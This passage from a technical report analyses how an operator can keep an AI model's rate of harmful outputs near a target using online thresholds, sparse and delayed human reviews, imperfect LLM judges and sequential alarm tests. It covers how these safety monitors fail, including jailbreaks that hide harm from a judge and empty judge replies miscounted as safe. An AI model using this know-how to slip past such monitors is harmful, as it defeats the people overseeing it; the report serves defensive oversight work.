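λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t − (η/p) × R_t × (L_t − α)).

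Without the ceiling, each output has probability p of causing a move 1/p times the usual size, so the average move is the same as if reviewers saw every output. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) traces this 1/p weighting to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which statisticians use when data are missing. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) applies the same weighting to ACI and lets the observation probability vary with the input.

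The assistant's reviewers see 2,000 outputs in a million, so p is 0.002 and each verdict has a weight of 500. With a step size of 0.001, one discovered harm lowers the threshold by 0.4995, about half its range. If the threshold was 0.45, it falls to about −0.05. The assistant then withholds everything for the next 50,000 outputs, a little over an hour, and the threshold takes about half a day to return to 0.45. At the target rate, reviewers find two harms a day.

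A smaller step makes the jumps smaller but loosens the guarantee. The threshold can fall at most η/p below 0. Averaging over the random choice of reviews removes the weights, so the usual sum gives

expected harmful releases ≤ αT + λ_1/η + 1/p.

Wang and Simeone prove a two-sided bound with the same terms for feedback that either arrives immediately or is lost. The table shows the tradeoff for the assistant when the threshold starts at 1.

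| Step size η | Fall after one discovered harm | Largest expected excess | Excess relative to the 100-day quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 600 | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.050 | 10,500 | 10.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 100,500 | 100.5% |

I would choose a value near 0.0001 here. A single discovery then moves the threshold by a tolerable amount, and the expected excess is about ten days' quota.

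Losing 99.8% of the verdicts adds only 500 harmful releases to the expected bound. This increase seems implausibly small because the bound averages over all the samples reviewers might have drawn, while an operator gets only one.

### One stream, one sample

Suppose a new jailbreak causes 1,000 harmful releases. Reviewers will find two of them on average, but there is a 14% chance that they find none, in which case the threshold doesn't fall. On average, 500 harmful outputs reach users before reviewers find the first one, and one time in 20 the number is about 1,500 or more.

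Over a longer period, these sampling errors partly cancel. If harmful releases occur at about the target rate, the weighted count for one day has a standard deviation of about 700 around a true number of 1,000. Over 100 days, the standard deviation is about 7,000 around 100,000. With a step of 0.0001, an unlucky sample (the worst one in 20) could add roughly 12,000 harmful releases to the expected excess of 10,500. The total would be about 122,000, a rate of 0.12%. That may be acceptable, but it is a weaker guarantee than the bound for complete verdicts, which holds for every stream.

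The weighting also requires every output to have a known, positive chance of review. If privacy rules kept reviewers from seeing 20% of the assistant's traffic, all 200,000 of those daily outputs could be harmful without changing the threshold.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could oversample conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the bias. Suppose the assistant's reviewers did this by spending half their time on the riskiest 5% of released outputs, as ranked by harm score. If 90% of harmful releases are in that 5%, the standard deviation of the daily count falls from about 690 to about 370. If only half are, it stays the same, because the greater precision at the top exactly offsets the loss elsewhere. A harm found among the low-scoring outputs would also have a weight of about 900 instead of 500, which makes the largest jumps larger. How much oversampling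 helps depends on the scorer, and a new jailbreak is likely to produce outputs that the scorer ranks least accurately.

Prior knowledge may also substitute for verdicts. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) builds such knowledge into the update while keeping a long-term coverage guarantee. An operator might use this method to favour thresholds that worked for the previous model.

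### When reviewers can track only a few outputs

Verdicts on the assistant's outputs are both scarce and late. With 2,000 reviews a day and a three-day wait, 6,000 reviews are pending at any time. Wang and Simeone designed their capacity-aware method for this combination. It assumes that the operator can track at most K pending outputs and that the verdict on any untracked output is lost.

For each new output, the method draws a random time limit and, if there is room, tracks the output until the verdict arrives or the limit expires. It drops expired outputs to make room for new ones. A verdict that takes d steps counts only if the time limit was at least d, so the update divides it by the probability of drawing such a limit. If one output in five gets a limit of ten steps or more, a verdict that takes ten steps has a weight of five.

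The method doesn't track outputs whose loss is already known. In Wang and Simeone's setting, the loss is known in advance at both the most and the least cautious choice. With a release filter, it is known in advance only for withheld outputs, so the operator would have to keep sampling when the threshold is at 1. The upper bound should still carry over.

If delays can be arbitrary up to a maximum d_max, the best design under their bound is simple. The method tracks each output for the full d_max steps with probability p and otherwise ignores it. For this design, Theorem 1 states that the expected average loss differs from its target by at most

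B/(ηT) + (K + 1)/(pT) + e^(−K × g(ℓ/K)),

where B is the highest possible score, ℓ = p × d_max limits the expected number of pending outputs, and g(x) = x − 1 − ln x. Raising p gives the method more verdicts and shrinks the second term. It also makes it more likely that all K places are full when a new output arrives, which increases the third.

With the best p, Wang and Simeone simplify the last two terms to

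(2e + 1) × (d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)).

Here e is 2.718, so the constant is about 6.4. With one place, the gap shrinks in proportion to the square root of d_max/T. With more places, its rate approaches the rate for unlimited tracking, and a capacity of about ln(T/d_max) is enough to match that rate up to a constant factor. For the assistant over ten years, that logarithm is about seven.

#### The assistant's numbers

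For the assistant, d_max is 3,000,000 outputs and the capacity K is 6,000. If it selected each output with probability p = 0.002, the expected number pending would equal the capacity, the third term would be 1, and the bound would be useless. Lowering p to 0.0018 leaves a tenth of the capacity free and makes the third term negligible. The table omits the learning term, which is at most 0.01% for a step of 0.0001 after 100 days.

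| Bound used | Permitted gap after 100 days | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified, K = 1 | over 100% | 18% |
| Simplified, K = 4 | 39% | 2.2% |
| Simplified, K = 6,000 | 19% | 0.53% |
| Theorem 1, K = 6,000 and p = 0.0018 | 3.3% | 0.09% |

Even the tightest of these permits a gap 33 times the 0.1% target after 100 days, and the permitted gap takes about nine years to shrink to the size of the target. Hiring more reviewers would hardly help, because the delay term accounts for three million of the 3.3 million harmful releases in the second term and would remain even if reviewers saw everything.

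#### The question-answering experiment

Wang and Simeone tested the method on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. An older question-answering system proposed a set of answers for each question, and the loss measured how little the words of the best answer in the set overlapped with those of a correct one. The target loss was 0.3. Delays were independent, with a mean of 30 questions and a maximum of 100, and they ran each setting 1,000 times.

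A simple benchmark tracked only the K most recent questions. When K was one, two or four, it received almost no verdicts, because few arrived that quickly, and its loss stayed near 1. It needed a K of at least 16 to approach the target. The capacity-aware method converged faster as K grew, and with K at eight it kept the loss close to the target for mean delays from 10 to 50 questions. With longer delays, it compensated for scarce and outdated verdicts by producing larger answer sets, which are less useful.

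The choice of time limits mattered. One version, which drew them from the same distribution as the delays, would have needed about 24 places. With only one or two, the loss settled well above the target.

With eight places, the simplified bound for arbitrary delays would have allowed a gap of 27 percentage points, so the method did much better than its worst case. The assistant might also do better than the table suggests. But a target of 0.3 is 300 times the assistant's target of 0.1%. At 0.3, almost every verdict contains some information about where the threshold should be, whereas at 0.1%, 999 verdicts in 1,000 report no harm.

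### When only released outputs get verdicts

Many systems get verdicts only on the outputs they release. For example, a user can't rate an answer that the system withheld. The basic rule still works in this case, but the missing verdicts matter when the operator wants to control the harm rate among released outputs or find out whether a looser threshold would be safe.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* presents a method for controlling the error rate among released answers using a thumbs up or down on each one. The method treats the choice of threshold as a "bandit" problem, in which a learner normally sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Here, though, a user's rating of a released answer also applies to every other threshold that would have released it. With 100 candidate thresholds, using these shared ratings reduces the bound on regret by a factor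 of ten.

The guarantee holds against an adversary who adapts to the system's past choices. The permitted number of errors above the target grows as √T, whereas the basic rule's excess stays fixed. If we set the unstated constants to 1 and use 100 thresholds, the permitted excess after 100 days is about 30,000 harmful releases, compared with a quota of 100,000 if the assistant releases nearly everything. The method also assumes that every released answer gets a rating, which is unrealistic for any public assistant.

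*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies prediction sets when feedback reveals the correct answer only if the set contains it, and otherwise shows only that the set missed. The paper also treats thresholds as bandit arms and allows an adaptive adversary, with target miss rates below 50%.

The paper's central lemma limits the excess miss rate to the average regret plus a remainder that should vanish. As printed, the lemma is circular. After M misses and H hits in T steps, one part of the remainder is ((1 − α)M − αH)/T, which equals M/T − α, the excess miss rate itself. Comparing the method directly with the set that contains every answer gives a valid bound on the miss rate, which is the sum of the average regret and a vanishing term, divided by (1 − α)(1 − 2α). If the average regret vanishes as promised,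 this bound tends to zero instead of α, because the loss function's weight on set size also vanishes. The method will then eventually be much more cautious than its target requires.

*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs even less information, only whether the chosen action succeeded and what it cost. The method uses the ACI update without clipping and relies on two extreme actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. The success rate then approaches its target on any sequence. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the cost also approaches the best achievable.

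This approach suits a rare harm poorly. For the assistant, "success" would mean no harmful release, and the target would be 99.9%. The action that always fails would be releasing something certain to be harmful. The theory also assumes that the target is well away from 0 and 1. In the cost analysis, the control variable can be as large as the maximum cost divided by one minus the target, which here is 1,000 times the maximum cost. The permitted error is then of order 1,000/√T, or about 10% after 100 days.

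### When only held-back outputs get verdicts

In some safety systems, a lightweight monitor handles most traffic and escalates a few cases to a person or a stronger model. Only the escalated cases are judged, so the system never checks the outputs it releases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* models this situation. At each step, the system can either issue a prediction set or query the correct answer, but not both.

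The method queries with probability T^(−1/3). Each query reveals how every candidate threshold would have performed, and the method gives more weight to thresholds that covered the answer with a small set. A query counts as a miss because it produces no prediction. The expected coverage falls short of a chosen level β by at most order T^(−1/3).

Over 100 million outputs, the method would make about 2,150 queries a day, close to the number of reviews the assistant already has. With 100 candidate thresholds, the regret bound permits a shortfall of 5.3 × T^(−1/3), or 1.1 percentage points, which is 11 times the assistant's target. The queries account for 0.2 points of that shortfall. Reducing the permitted shortfall to 0.1 points would take about 400 years of traffic.

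According to the same paper, choosing when to query based on earlier results cannot improve the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the adversary fixes the whole stream in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who watch what the filter blocks and adjust.

The table compares the main options for the assistant, whose target is 0.1%. It uses a step size of 0.0001 where one is needed.

| Verdicts available | Data stream | Excess shrinks roughly as | Permitted excess after 100 days |
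|---|---|---|---|
| Random 0.2%, immediate | any | 1/T | 0.01%, on average over samples |
| Random 0.18%, up to three days late | any | 1/T | 3.3%, on average over samples |
| Every released output, immediate | adaptive adversary | 1/√T | 0.03%, with constants set to 1 |
| Only queried outputs, 0.2% | fixed in advance | 1/T^(1/3) | 1.1%, on average over queries |

If the assistant could get its 2,000 daily verdicts within minutes, random reviews would be the most practical choice.

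### Why user reports are not a random sample

User reports are free and often arrive quickly, but nobody knows the probability that a given output will be reported, which depends on the type of harm. A user who receives an insult may report it, but one who used a jailbreak to get instructions for a crime probably won't, because they got what they wanted.

Suppose 500 users a day receive harmful outputs they didn't want, and 1% of them report it. Another 10,000 users get harmful outputs through a jailbreak, and 0.01% of them report it. The operator sees six reports. Weighting each report by 100, which is correct for the first group, gives an estimate of 600 harmful outputs when the true number is 10,500.

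More reports wouldn't fix this. Tu and Giesecke prove that coverage on the steps without feedback can't be determined from the data unless we assume something about how the feedback arises. Their guarantee assumes that feedback is missing completely at random, which isn't true of user reports.

*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulation where the system records only the outcome of the action it took. Over 20,000 steps, ordinary ACI stayed almost exactly on its 10% target for the recorded outcomes. Its coverage over all the steps where that action might have been taken moved further from the target as the difference between recorded and unrecorded cases grew. Weighting by the selection probability kept coverage close to that of an ideal benchmark. The weighting requires a known selection probability and no hidden factor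 that affects both the selection and the outcome, and user reports meet neither condition.

Reports can still make the assistant safer. The operator could use random reviews for the usual update and lower the threshold a little further after each credible report, but never below 0. The upper bound still holds, for the same reason it holds when the threshold has a ceiling. However, a group of users could file false reports to make the assistant withhold harmless answers, so someone would have to check reports before they affect the threshold.

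## What happens when the verdicts come from an imperfect judge?

With an imperfect judge, the online rule controls the rate of outputs that the judge flags as harmful, and the true rate of harm can be higher or lower. Small judge errors matter a great deal when the harm is rare. With a target of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless outputs would make the hypothetical assistant withhold about half its traffic. Human checks can correct for the judge's errors, but reviewers have to keep checking as the traffic changes.

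Judge models are fast and cheap. One could examine all million of the assistant's daily outputs within seconds, so the operator would no longer wait three days for verdicts on a 0.2% sample. This would remove the delay term of three million harmful releases but add the judge's own errors.

### The judge-error formula

Suppose the judge gives an immediate verdict on every released output. It can miss a harmful release or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, so

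real harmful releases = recorded harmful releases + missed ones − false alarms.

The online rule limits only the number of releases that the judge records as harmful. With a step size of 0.01 and a threshold that starts at 1, the actual number of harmful releases is therefore at most αT + 101, plus the harmful releases the judge missed, minus the harmless ones it recorded as harmful. This bound holds for any pattern of judge errors.

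Let s be the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful releases that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless releases that it flags. If the true rate of harmful releases is r and the system withholds few outputs, the judge reports a rate of

sr + f(1 − r).

When the rule holds this reported rate at α, the true rate is

r = (α − f)/(s − f).

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the judge does better than chance (s above f).

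Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful releases and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. With α = 0.001, the true rate of harmful releases is 0.0005/0.8995, or about 0.056%. The judge flags 1,000 outputs a day, half of them wrongly. The assistant releases about 556 harmful outputs a day, well under the 1,000 its operator was willing to accept, but it withholds more harmless answers than it needs to.

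If the detection rate falls to 45%, perhaps because a new kind of harm appears, the judge at first reports only about 750 harmful releases a day. The rule then raises the threshold until the count is back at 1,000. By that point the true rate has doubled to about 0.11%, while the measured rate is still 0.1%. The operator would see only a higher threshold, which safer traffic would also produce. Users who disguise harm from the judge therefore invalidate any guarantee computed from its verdicts.

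False positives have the opposite effect and make the system withhold too much. If the judge still catches 90% of harm but wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless outputs, releasing everything would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day, twice the quota. The threshold therefore falls until the assistant releases only about half its outputs, and false alarms use up nearly the whole quota. The formula gives a negative rate in this case because it assumes the system withholds little. With a 10% target, the same judge's errors would matter little, and the true rate would be 10.9%.

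### Human checks and a corrected target

If the operator knows s and f, the simplest fix is to change the target for the reported rate. To hold the true rate at 0.1%, the target should be 0.1% × s + 99.9% × f. That is 0.14% for the judge with few false alarms and 0.29% for the one with many. With the 0.29% target, the system would no longer shut out half the traffic.

Reviewers can estimate both error rates by checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts. When the harm is rare, they must estimate f very precisely, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in f moves the true rate by about 0.011 points, a ninth of the target. If f is 0.05%, estimating it that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 192,000 harmless outputs, or 96 days of the assistant's reviews.

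Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give confidence intervals that allow for this uncertainty. They tested these intervals with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. That width may be acceptable for comparing chatbots, but it is around 200 times the assistant's target.

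The correction allows the amount of harm to change after calibration, but it assumes that s and f stay the same. If s fell from 0.9 to 0.45 while the operator kept the corrected target of 0.14%, the true rate would be 0.2%.

A judge's error rates can also change when the operator replaces the model it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Using one calibration for both models could make an operator confident that the better model was worse. The formula divides by s − f, so a small s − f magnifies any calibration error.

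No correction can help if the judge's findings never reach the controller. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge often noticed such problems, but its form had no category for them. In a set of 220 conversations, it described a faulty order confirmation or shopping cart 114 times and filed 113 of those under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the form anyway and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. With no flags at all, s and f are both zero and the formula becomes 0/0. An online rule given these verdicts would raise the threshold to 1 and leave it there.

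#### Choosing which verdicts to check

Checking only the outputs that the judge flags reveals false alarms but not missed harm, even though harm is much more common among flagged outputs. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measures how misleading incomplete labels can be. On a stream where 23.4% of labels were missing, the detection rate calculated from the available labels was 47.3 percentage points too low. Filling the gaps with calibrated estimates cut the error to 0.8 points. On one stream, though, this kind of correction stopped working once labels also arrived late.

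A safer option is the weighted oversampling with known probabilities described earlier. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) concerns methods of this kind, which send people the cases where the judge is least certain. The benefit may be small, since *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof that choosing cases by uncertainty is no better in the long run than checking at a fixed rate when estimating an average with the judge's help.

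### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's verdicts on all the data and corrects their average with a small number of human labels. It doesn't need separate estimates of s and f. In its basic form, the estimate is

judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on the checked outputs.

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.0005, so it flags about 0.14% of outputs. Over 100 days, reviewers check 200,000 outputs and should find about 200 harmful releases. The judge would flag about 280 of the same outputs. The correction is (200 − 280)/200,000, or −0.04 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 0.1%.

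The operator can give the judge's verdicts less weight by multiplying them by a number ω between 0 and 1 in both places. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as ω depends only on past data and the human labels come from the same traffic as the verdicts they correct. The paper uses the estimate to raise alarms, but an operator could also use it to set a release threshold.

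A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The table shows how many human checks each method needs to match the precision of human checks alone, assuming the true rate is 0.1%, s is 0.9 and the judge examines unlimited traffic. The figures for the judge-error formula follow from a variance formula that Lee and colleagues derive.

| Method | Checks needed, f = 0.05% | Checks needed, f = 0.2% |
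|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 100% | 100% |
| Judge-error formula | 73% | 259% |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 60% | 210% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 42% | 72% |

If the judge raises few false alarms and its verdicts are given the best weight (0.64), the assistant's 2,000 daily reviews would be worth about 4,700. If the judge raises more false alarms, trusting it fully would be worse than ignoring it.

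To use this in the online rule, let L̂_t be the loss according to the judge and L_t the loss according to a reviewer. As before, R_t is 1 if a reviewer checks output t (probability p) and 0 otherwise. The update then uses

ωL̂_t + (R_t/p)(L_t − ωL̂_t)

in place of the loss. Its average over the random choice of checks is exactly L_t. The bound for randomly sampled verdicts therefore still applies, with the same expected excess of at most λ_1/η + 1/p when reviewers answer immediately. If they take three days, the worst-case delay term returns, because the judge could miss everything in the meantime. In practice, a judge that recognised even half of a new attack would start lowering the threshold at once.

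#### Old human checks

The guarantee for prediction-powered inference requires fresh human labels. With old labels, the estimate is unbiased only if the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hasn't changed, and that gap changes with the rate of harmful outputs even if the judge stays the same. Lee and colleagues demonstrated the resulting bias in simulations. The judge-error formula stayed unbiased in those simulations because s and f were constant.

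Suppose the operator calibrates when the true rate is 0.056%, and then a jailbreak raises it to 1%.

| Estimate of the true rate (1%) | If s stays at 0.9 | If s falls to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Judge-error formula, old s and f | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| Prediction-powered, old human checks | 0.91% | 0.46% |
| Prediction-powered, fresh random checks | 1.00% on average | 1.00% on average |

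Fresh checks are the only option here that works when the judge's errors change in an unknown way. They also help show whether a change in the reported rate comes from the assistant or the judge. *Who Drifted* uses human labels for this purpose.

### Online methods for corrupted feedback

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study prediction sets when reports of whether a set missed the true answer are sometimes wrong. They correct for these errors within the update. Their main bound grows with the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of unreported misses, because the two kinds of error offset each other.

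With a 10% target, however, equal error rates produce far more false alarms than unreported misses, because sets that contain the answer outnumber those that miss it nine to one. In a test on 10,000 images from 100 classes, the ordinary rule therefore made its sets too large, and when errors were frequent, the sets included almost every class. The imbalance would be much larger at the assistant's target, where harmless releases outnumber harmful ones 999 to one.

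The first of their two remedies is filtering. A prediction set that contains every possible answer must contain the correct one, so the method ignores any report that it missed. This keeps false reports from pushing the threshold ever further out of range. The release rule already does the same for withheld outputs, since their loss is zero without any verdict. Filtering doesn't correct wrong verdicts on released outputs.

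The second remedy, active compensation, also adjusts each report for the estimated error rate. If reports are wrong with probability p in both directions, it replaces a report e of 0 or 1 with (e − p)/(1 − 2p). This is the judge-error formula applied to one verdict at a time. For a judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.0005, the equivalent adjustment would count a flagged output as 1.11 harmful releases and an unflagged output as −0.00056.

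The method estimates p by issuing some sets whose outcome is certain, because they contain either every answer or none, and comparing the reports with the truth. Fifty such probes were enough to keep coverage close to 90% in the image test. The assistant has no equivalent probe, because no threshold guarantees that a released output is harmful. Its operator would have to rely on human checks or give the judge examples already known to be harmful or harmless. Those examples would measure only how well the judge detects familiar harms.

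Wang and colleagues analyse two assumptions about how errors change. Under the first, each report is wrong independently with a fixed probability below 50%. Under the second, errors come in long spells, so the method probes once at the start of each block and assumes that the reports' status, right or wrong, holds until the next probe. The permitted gap is then roughly the share of reports in a block whose status differs from the probed one's. The formula counts these differing reports, although the paper describes it as limiting how often the status switches. A single switch halfway through a block makes half the reports differ. The gap stays within a tenth of the assistant's target only if no more than about one report in 10,000 differs.

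In a test on photo ratings, errors came in spells and affected half of all reports. Coverage stayed near its target when probes were frequent. When the probes were too far apart relative to the length of the spells, the correction was out of date and the sets became larger than necessary.

### Noticing a change without human labels

Human checks are expensive, so an operator might hope to detect problems from the classifiers' scores alone. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested whether this works on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The main experiment had 800 runs, one for each combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. The shifts included paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts that mixed languages, and jailbreaks from public collections.

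Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 shifted ones. A monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from the start of the run, and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed too much. It raised an alarm in every run. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm in a matching run without a shift. The average delay with the 100-score window was about 40 prompts.

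These shifts were much easier to detect than ordinary drift, because harmless prompts gave way to mostly harmful ones. An alarm showed that the scores had changed, which can happen even when the classifier works perfectly. In one type of shift, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut off each text after 1,000 characters. As a result, the classifiers received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 prompts, yet the monitor still raised alarms.

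The monitor's false-alarm rate also depended on the choice of harmless traffic. It was 4.3% on prompts from a single source and 23.4% on a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. An operator could use such alarms to decide when to order extra human checks, but can't tell from them whether s or f has changed.

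#### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tried to recalibrate the classifiers without new labels by reweighting old examples to match the new traffic, as CoFact does. The right weight for an example is a density ratio, which is how common that kind of example is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Leong estimated this ratio by training a simple model on the classifiers' internal representations to tell old examples from new ones.

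For three of the four classifiers, the simple model separated old examples from new ones perfectly, which is easy with only 300 old examples and representations of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. It classified every old example as completely unlike the new traffic, so all of them received the minimum weight. Equal weights have almost no effect, so the method stopped adapting without any error message. For one classifier, a milder form of the problem appeared even when both sets came from the same traffic.

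Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of public jailbreak prompts whose true label was in the classifier's prediction set from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong measured this gain only for the jailbreaks. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the results don't show how well reweighting handles a change in wording alone.

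### When the judge returns no verdict

Reasoning models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and this counts towards the limit on the length of a reply. Leong asked three of them, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts with a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments). None returned any scores, because the hidden reasoning used up all the tokens. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model returned a score for at least 99 of the 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

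In an earlier test, Leong's software treated each empty reply as a score of 1, the highest risk, so several models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous. Software with the opposite default would have marked all those prompts as safe.

Intermediate limits can be worse, because failures may then be more common on harmful content. For half of o3's replies to be valid, the limit had to be 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 tokens on harmful prompts with attack strings attached. The harmful prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. At a limit of 100 tokens, 45% of replies to the harmful prompts were valid. If the software counted the rest as harmless, the detection rate could be no higher than 45%, as in the example where the true rate of harmful releases doubled.

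The operator should therefore record an empty reply as a missing verdict and ask the judge again with a higher limit. Counting it as a harmful release would preserve the upper bound, but if the judge returned empty replies for even 1% of harmless outputs, the assistant could release only about a tenth of its traffic.

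## How do these controllers compare with tests that only raise an alarm?

A sequential test can warn an operator that the rate of harmful outputs has passed a limit, and its probability of ever raising a false alarm stays low however long it runs. The warning doesn't reduce harm until someone acts on it. If verdicts take three days, the alarm comes about three days later, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds. The same delay raises the controller's bound on harmful releases by three million, though the alarm can't prevent harm during those three days either.

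### Two uses for the same evidence

An online controller changes what the system releases, while an alarm tests whether the harm rate of the system as it stands is above a limit. Both can use the running sum of L_t − α, which rises by almost 1 after a harmful release and falls by α after any other output. Without clipping, the controller's release threshold equals its starting value minus η times this sum.

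*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out this connection for the update rule of Feldman and colleagues. The controller uses the accumulated evidence to set a new threshold after every step, while the test only accumulates evidence and stops when there is enough to report a violation.

A controller therefore reacts to chance as well as to real changes. With a step size of 0.0001 and random reviews, each harm that reviewers find lowers the hypothetical assistant's threshold by 0.05, including the two a day they find when the rate is exactly on target. A test will probably run on the same data for years without raising an alarm.

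### The betting test

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the harm rate is above α. Each verdict multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ(L − α),

where κ is the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability the operator will accept. For δ = 5%, that level is 20. The bet can change from one verdict to the next, but it may depend only on earlier verdicts. It must be at least 0 and below 1/α, which keeps the wealth positive.

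The null hypothesis is that, at every step, the expected loss given all earlier losses is at most α:

E[L_t | L_1, …, L_{t−1}] ≤ α for every t.

A false alarm is an alarm that sounds when this is true. The null doesn't require independent outputs or a constant harm rate.

Under the null, the multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet. Suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. At any later time T, the expected wealth is still at most 1. The wealth is at least 20 if the alarm has sounded and is never negative, so

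20 × P(alarm by time T) ≤ 1.

The probability of an alarm by time T is therefore at most 5% for every T, so it is also at most 5% over the whole life of the system. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

Ordinary significance tests lack this property because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. In a simulation of forecast comparisons, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) found that common tests with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives up to 15% of the time when the user could stop early.

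### How long it takes to detect a higher rate

Suppose the assistant's true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the verdicts on its 2,000 daily reviews are independent. The wealth grows fastest with a bet of about 1.001. A harmful release then doubles the wealth, and any other review reduces it by about 0.1%. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios of the two rates, the form that Henzi and Ziegel derive for the best bet on a yes-or-no event. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

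0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.00039 per review.

The logarithm of the wealth has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 7,700 reviews. That is about four days of reviewing, plus three days of waiting for the verdicts. The true average is nearer 8,400 reviews because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. About one time in 20, the test needs more than 11 days of reviews.

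The table repeats the simple calculation for other rates, using the best bet for each. The last two columns include the three-day wait.

| True rate | Effect of one harmful release on wealth | Reviews needed | Days until the alarm | Harmful releases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | × 1.5 | 27,700 | 16.8 | 25,200 |
| 0.2% | × 2 | 7,700 | 6.9 | 13,700 |
| 0.5% | × 5 | 740 | 3.4 | 16,800 |
| 1% | × 10 | 210 | 3.1 | 31,100 |

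When the rate of harmful outputs increases sharply, nearly all the time needed to detect the change is spent waiting for verdicts, so hiring more reviewers would hardly help. When the increase is small, most of the time is spent collecting evidence.

The operator won't know the new rate in advance and could bet too much. If the operator used the best bet for a 1% rate and the true rate was 0.2%, the wealth would shrink over time and the alarm would probably never sound. Timans and colleagues use a formula that approximates the best bet from past losses. At a true rate of 0.2%, this formula gives a bet of about 0.5, half the best size, and the test needs about 9,600 reviews. The approximation seems too cautious for rare harms.

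### The controller under the same delay

With the same reviews and the same three-day wait, Wang and Simeone's bound for the controller allows about 3.3 million harmful releases above the target after 100 days. If the rate of harmful outputs doubles, the alarm sounds after about 6,900 excess harmful releases. The first number covers every possible stream of traffic and the second is an estimate for one scenario, so they aren't directly comparable. If every output suddenly became harmful, three million would go out before the first verdict arrived with either method.

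In the scenario where the rate doubles, the controller would probably reduce harm sooner than the test. It starts to respond when the first verdicts arrive on the fourth day. With a step size of 0.0001, its threshold falls by about 0.1 a day on average until the rate is back on target. The test would still be collecting evidence for most of that time, and the operator would have to choose a new threshold after the alarm.

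An operator can also run the test on a system that already has a controller, because the null hypothesis allows the threshold to depend on earlier verdicts. The alarm's limit should be higher than the controller's target, perhaps 0.2% for a target of 0.1%, since a working controller keeps the rate near the target but the rate often rises above it for a while. An alarm would then suggest that the controller was failing to keep the rate near its target.

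### Testing a running average

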